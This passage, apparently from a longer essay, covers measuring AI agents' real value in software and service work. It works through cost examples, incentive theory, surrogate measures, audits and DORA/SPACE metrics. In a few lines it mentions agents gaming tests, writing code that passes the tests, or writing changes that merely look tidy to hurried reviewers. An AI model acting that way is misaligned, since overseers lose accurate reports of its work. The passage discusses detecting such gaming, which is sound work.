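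Mazeika and colleagues also calculate how much cheaper the whole set of projects would be if clients used an agent wherever it succeeds at a lower cost and a freelancer everywhere else. They call this "autoflation". The calculation includes the cost of successful attempts but not of failed ones, and a client can't know in advance which will fail.

Suppose a client has 100 projects that would each cost $200, the benchmark's median, and tries an agent on all of them at $50 per attempt. If 41 succeed, the autoflation method gives a saving of 41 × $150, or $6,150, which is 31% of the original cost. But the client also pays $2,950 for the 59 failed attempts. Checking those failures costs about another $1,120, at $100 an hour and about 11 minutes each, the average for the benchmark's judges. The real saving is about $2,080, or 10%.

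The result depends heavily on project prices. At the benchmark's average of $633 each, the client would save about 31%, provided the agent did equally well on expensive work. If each attempt cost $150, the client would lose money on the $200 projects. In 2025 an attempt cost $2.34 on average, but at a success rate of 2.5% the client would still have lost about $1,600, mostly on checking bad work.

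Even this calculation assumes that accepted work stays accepted. Nobody has made the ring or built the bathroom from an agent's design, so the benchmark can't show how often a client would find a fault later and pay a professional to fix it.

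## Measurement designs that resist busywork

A better count solves only part of the busywork problem. A company also has to decide when to measure, who judges the work, and whether anyone's pay depends on the result. Economists and medical statisticians studied these questions long before AI agents existed.

### Rewarding one task out of several

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure part of the work and tie pay to it. They discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, writing and creative thinking. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may produce more pieces but take less care over quality or the machines.

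In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Suppose the employer can measure task 1 perfectly and task 2 not at all. The best reward for each unit of task 1 is then:

*reward = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)*

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. The ratio C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂ comes from the worker's cost of effort and is how much effort task 2 loses when task 1 gains one unit. So the best reward is the value of the measured work minus the value of the work it displaces.

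For example, suppose an extra hour of coding is worth $150 to the accounting company and an extra hour of careful review is worth $200. If each hour added to coding takes half an hour from review, the best reward for coding is $150 − 0.5 × $200, or $50. If it takes 45 minutes from review, the best reward is zero, even though coding is valuable and the company can measure it perfectly. When the measure is noisy, the best reward is smaller still, because workers dislike pay that depends partly on luck.

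Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case where any bonus is a mistake. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful. If effort spent on speed leaves less for care, and the job is worthless without care, a bonus for speed draws all the effort away from care, so a fixed fee is best. This result depends on strong assumptions, including that the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Where those assumptions hold only partly, a small bonus may still be better than none.

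An engineer who directs agents can raise the number of merged changes with little extra effort, so it is mostly the reviewers who have less attention for other work. A bonus for merges would then reward the engineer for adding to the reviewers' workload. Besides weaker rewards, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest restricting which tasks people take on, or putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another.

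### When an early measure can stand for a late one

Many outcomes a company cares about arrive too late to guide its decisions. Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to know whether a cancer drug prolongs life but can so far measure only tumour size. They call the early measure a surrogate outcome.

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions under which this substitution works. The main one, which Prentice proposed in 1989, is that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the surrogate. Once researchers know a person's surrogate and background, also knowing whether that person got the treatment should not help them predict the late outcome.

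Merged code doesn't meet this condition very well. Xia and Miller found that bug fixes replaced agents' merged lines at about 1.5 times the rate for human lines in the same project, so counting merges leaves out part of the agent's effect.

The link between the early and late measures must also be the same in the new setting as in the data that established it. Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertisements. Clicks predict purchases when the advertisements are informative, but clickbait attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Similarly, a company may know from its 2023 records that teams with more commits shipped more useful features, but people wrote nearly all of those commits, so the link may not hold for agents.

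Using several surrogates helps when each captures a different part of the effect. Athey and colleagues combine them into an index, weighting each by how well it predicted the late outcome in earlier data. Suppose that in the accounting company's records, the renewal rate rises by 0.2 percentage points for each additional percentage point of customers who use a new feature in its first month, and falls by 0.5 points for each additional support call per hundred customers. If an agent's feature raises use by ten points and adds two calls per hundred customers, the index predicts that the renewal rate will rise by 10 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.5, or one point.

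Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California whose results over nine years were already known. Using six quarters of data on employment, earnings and benefits, their estimate came close to the long-term effect on employment. But a company can't test the conditions with early data alone, so it has to check a year later whether renewals rose as predicted. It should also expect the weights to change as agents change.

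### One month of pull requests

Suppose an agent at the accounting company opens 100 pull requests in a month. Each costs $40 in computing and takes a person half an hour to review, at $100 an hour. The team merges 60 of them but later has to revert six, and each reversal requires five hours of repairs. Of the 54 that remain, 30 are priorities that each save an engineer six hours. The other 24 are extras, such as a new colour scheme for an internal page, and are worth $100 each.

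A dashboard that credits every merge with six hours and subtracts only the cost of computing would show a gain of $32,000. The table corrects this figure step by step.

| Step | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Six hours for each of 60 merges, less computing | | $32,000 |
| Subtract review of all 100 requests | −$5,000 | $27,000 |
| Remove credit for the six reverted changes | −$3,600 | $23,400 |
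| Subtract repairs after the reversals | −$3,000 | $20,400 |
| Value the 24 extras at $100 instead of $600 | −$12,000 | $8,400 |

The agent is still worth having, but the dashboard overstates its value almost fourfold, and about half of the overstatement comes from the extras. Those 24 changes are worth $2,400 and cost $2,160 in computing and review, a net gain of only $240. If at least three of the 40 rejected requests were also extras, the company lost money on extras overall. The $8,400 also leaves out the time people spent prompting, which would erase the whole gain at 50 minutes per request.

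Now suppose the company starts rewarding merges. The next month, the team has the agent open 50 more requests, all extras, and merges and reverts them at the same rates as before. The dashboard's figure rises from $32,000 to $48,000, but net value falls from $8,400 to $5,100, because the surviving extras bring in $2,700 and the additional computing, review and repairs cost $6,000.

### Fixing priorities before the work starts

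A company can avoid most of the error that extra work introduces by writing down what it wants, and roughly what each item is worth, before anyone starts. Only items on the list then earn full credit. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend a similar restriction on tasks, and developers in METR's trials likewise listed their tasks before random assignment.

A list also discourages people from starting more than they can finish. CircleCI, which sells software for building and testing code, analysed over 22 million automated runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in its newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026), reports that daily activity on feature branches, the separate copies of a codebase where developers prepare changes, had grown by 40% since the first quarter. Builds were failing less often, but most teams weren't delivering any faster.

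A fixed list takes planning, and it leaves out good ideas that turn up in the middle of the month. Some of the small faults that Anthropic's staff fixed with Claude had annoyed people for months without becoming a priority. A company could set aside a tenth of its requests for such work and value it separately. The list can also fail if its writers expect credit for finishing it, since they then have a reason to choose easy items and overestimate their worth. It is safer for the future users of the work to set the values.

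### Acceptance by someone who bears the consequences

An agent can still do high-priority work badly. The best judge of quality is often the person who will have to repair the code or answer the customer, because they lose time later if they approve bad work. Hiding from the judge whether a person or an agent did the work removes one source of prejudice.

Existing studies usually use only part of this design. METR's maintainers judged blind, and METR corrected for their inconsistency, but the maintainers didn't bear the consequences of what they accepted. Judges in the Remote Labor Index knew which work came from the agent and weren't the clients. Intercom's customers do bear the consequences, but many never say whether the answer helped.

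Careful review takes a lot of work, and its quality drops under pressure. At the company that told engineers to double their output, most of the additional code was approved without comment or got no human review. Blinding also fails when reviewers recognise an agent's style. A reviewer who shares in a bonus for merges has a reason to approve bad work, even if it means more repairs later.

### Checking again after weeks or months

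Some faults appear only after the merge, so a company can label each change and check it again after, say, 30 and 180 days. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* cites Yue Liu and colleagues' analysis of over 300,000 AI-written commits. More than 15% of the commits introduced at least one quality problem, and nearly a quarter of those problems remained in the code long-term.

Those lingering problems also show a weakness of survival as a measure. Code can survive because it works well or because nobody has looked at it. If no customer ever clicks the invoice button, nobody will report its faults, and its code will survive. Survival is therefore much more informative alongside a count of the feature's users.

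Monthly figures are also noisy. If the true rate of reversals is 10%, a team that merges 60 changes will usually see between 2 and 11 reversals in a month by chance, so a rise from 6 to 9 is no reason to change tools. If managers punish reversals anyway, engineers may leave bad code in place or replace it quietly in a later change, and the count of reversals will then understate how much bad code was merged.

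### Counting everyone's time

A full accounting of an agent's work includes the time of people who didn't ask for it, such as reviewers. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* also cites Feiyang Xu and colleagues, who found that experienced developers reviewed 6.5% more code after AI tools arrived and their own productivity fell by 19%. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that engineering leaders surveyed by the software company Atlassian said they spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did.

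Conaway recommends tracking the cost per accepted change and the rework rate. In the invented month, computing costs $67 per merge, and adding review raises the total to $150. Adding repairs and dividing by the 54 changes that survived brings the cost to $222 per surviving change.

Time spent on review is hard to measure. A code review system records when a review began and ended but not whether the reviewer took a break in between, and few people fill in time sheets accurately. Targets for low cost also give people a reason to skip reviews. In the invented month, skipping review would seem to save $5,000, and the cost of any missed faults would appear in the accounts only later.

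### Rolling out by team

None of these checks shows what the team would have done without the agent. To estimate that, a company can randomly choose which teams get the agent first and compare them with the teams still waiting. This staggered rollout is easier to defend than permanently denying some teams the agent, because every team eventually gets it.

An agent can help one engineer while creating work for a teammate. Randomising whole teams rather than individuals puts both people in the same arm of the trial, so the comparison includes both the gain and the extra work. Microsoft's trial of its office assistant randomised individual workers, so it missed most of any extra work created for their colleagues.

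METR has considered randomising developers instead of tasks, so that each works either with or without AI throughout. Developers would then withhold fewer tasks, but those keenest on AI would be even less willing to take part, and the trial would be worse at detecting small effects. Randomising teams reduces precision further. If output normally differs between teams by about 30% and ten of 20 teams get the agent, the estimate has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points either way. Comparing each team with its own past narrows the margin, but a small company still could not detect a 5% gain this way.

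A staggered rollout also fails as a measurement if waiting teams use the agent through personal accounts, or if it ends while the tool is still a novelty. If nobody will work without AI any more, a company can still randomise who gets the newer model, as METR did in its November pilot, but this measures only the effect of the upgrade.

### Auditing a random sample

A company that can't afford to examine every change closely can examine a few, provided someone outside the team picks them at random after the work is finished. Having an auditor spend half an hour on each of 20 merges from the invented month would cost $1,000. The sample will usually contain between five and 11 extras, which implies between 15 and 33 among all 60 merges. That range is wide, but even 15 extras would show that the $32,000 figure was far too high.

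Audits also deter padding. If an engineer makes ten pointless requests in a month, auditors who check one request in ten have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of picking at least one of them.

Sampling can miss rare disasters. If one of the 60 merges contains a serious security hole, a sample of 20 will include it only a third of the time, and the auditor may still overlook it. Companies need to check every risky change and sample the routine work. The sample must also include the record of how the agent worked, at least where the agent could have gamed the tests.

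### Several measures, kept apart from pay

The best-known advice on combining measures comes from SPACE and DORA. *The SPACE of Developer Productivity* (Forsgren, Storey and colleagues, 2021) groups measures under satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. It recommends a handful of measures that together cover at least three of these groups and include at least one survey question. A team that already counts commits gains little by adding pull requests and coding time, because all three measure activity. It would do better to add the time a pull request takes to merge and ask developers how productive they feel.

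They deliberately choose measures that counterbalance each other. A team can merge faster by reviewing less, but its score for review quality should then fall. They also advise companies to report results only for groups, and never to reward or penalise developers on activity alone. Even good outcome measures can mislead. Staff retention worked well for judging AI interviewers, but some managers block transfers to protect their retention figures.

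The framework is expert advice drawn from earlier research, and the paper doesn't test whether teams that adopt it deliver more. Its survey measures also need careful interpretation. InfoQ reports that the share of developers in Atlassian's survey who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The tools surely didn't get that much worse, so changes in expectations or in who answered probably explain part of the fall.

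DORA's measures cover a narrower part of the work, from commit to deployment, when a change goes live for users. Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, lists five:

| Measure | Group |
|---|---|
| Time from commit to deployment | throughput |
| Frequency of deployments | throughput |
| Time to recover from a failed deployment | throughput |
| Share of deployments that need immediate repair | instability |
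| Share of deployments that are unplanned fixes after an incident | instability |

Harvey warns against turning DORA's software delivery metrics into goals, relying on only one of them, or using them to compare very different applications. DORA has also changed the list as evidence came in. Harvey (2026) recounts in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* that the failure rate didn't correlate well with the other measures in the first study, in 2014, and that DORA added the rate of unplanned fixes only in 2024.

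DORA bases its advice mostly on surveys. *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on nearly 5,000 responses from June and July of that year. Teams that used more AI reported higher throughput but also higher instability. DORA had usually found that fast teams were also stable, so a company that tracked only speed could have assumed that stability was improving too. However, respondents estimated their own teams' figures, the results are correlations, and 61% of respondents had never used AI in a mode that works without direct oversight. The survey is therefore better evidence for measuring speed and stability together than for the effect of agents.

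Balanced measures can also improve together without any gain in value. Suppose a team makes 20 deployments a month and four of them fail, a failure rate of 20%. An agent then deploys 20 trivial wording changes to a help page each month, and none fails. The team now deploys twice as often and its failure rate has halved to 10%, but customers have gained almost nothing and four deployments a month still fail. DORA's measures work best for a team that has already decided its changes are worth making.

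Keeping the figures away from pay and promotion removes much of the reason to inflate them with busywork. *Five years later*, Brian Houck's account in Engineering Enablement of a reunion with his SPACE co-authors, describes how Jenna Butler's group at Microsoft shares broad trends but doesn't let managers look up individuals' data. Some other organisations bundle their metrics so that nobody can raise one without answering for the rest. Managers who can't see individual data still have to decide on promotions, and they may rely on impressions that are no fairer.

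### Slow results, shared credit and gamed judges

Managers have good reasons to prefer counts. A company choosing between two agents this week can't wait a year for renewals, and by then it may be using neither, so it has to rely on early measures. It can still use the later results to find out which early measures to trust next time.

Credit is also hard to divide. If renewals rise after the invoice button appears, the cause may be the button, a price cut or better support. If the company can offer the button to some customers before others, comparing the two groups can help separate these causes. Otherwise, judging the whole product team is more honest than inventing a share of the credit for each engineer or agent.

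Human judgments can also be gamed. At Facebook, managers traded good ratings for high survey scores, and an agent can learn to write changes that look tidy to a hurried reviewer. A company can test its reviewers by occasionally submitting a change with a known fault and removing it before release. It can also rotate reviewers so that colleagues and agents don't learn to please one person. Both methods take time and can annoy people.

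The cost of measurement also reduces the agent's value. In the invented month, the audit alone would use up 12% of the $8,400. Fixed priorities, full costing and a later look at reversals would correct every error in the table, and a team already has most of the records it needs for them. Randomised rollouts and large audits make more sense for occasional decisions, such as whether to buy an agent for 2,000 people.

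### When an activity metric is good enough

A metric is good enough when every easy way of improving it also produces the result the company wants. Houck's example is the time a new employee takes to submit a first code change. A manager can game this by assigning something trivial, but the new employee still has to set up the software and learn how the team works. Houck reports that even trivial first changes lead to better long-term results.

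Counts also work for uniform jobs that someone has already judged worthwhile. If a company must move 400 files from an outdated library to a new one, the number of files moved is a fair measure of progress, as long as tests show that each still works. Splitting files to raise the count would be easy to notice, and the job ends once all 400 have been moved.

Activity is also the right measure for questions about cost or adoption. Conaway suggests tracking token use by team, application or purpose. If a company misreads these figures when it sets a budget or plans training, it can easily correct the mistake. It needs stronger evidence before it cuts jobs, sets pay or signs a three-year contract.

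### Common metrics and what to pair with them

| Metric | What it shows | How people or agents inflate it | What to pair it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | computing use and cost | idle agents, long conversations, needless jobs | cost per accepted change, by team |
| Weekly users | whether people have tried the tool | one prompt a week | a survey of what they use it for |
| Lines of code | how much text changed | wordy or duplicated code | complexity and later bug fixes |
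| Suggestions accepted | whether code looked plausible at the time | accepting first and rewriting later | share of the code still in place after 30 days |
| Commits and pull requests | pace of proposed work | splitting changes, adding extras | share that were priorities |
| Tests passed | correct results in the cases tested | weak tests, code written for the test | hidden tests and a maintainer's review |
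| Merged changes | that someone or something approved them | skipping review, easy extras | reviewers' hours, reversals and use |
| Deployments or releases | how often changes reach users | many trivial releases | number of failures and use of new features |
| Hours saved | the reported or estimated size of the work | generous estimates, jobs nobody needed | priorities set in advance and a staggered rollout |
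| Queries resolved | conversations that ended without a person | making staff hard to reach | repeat contact by any channel and closed accounts |
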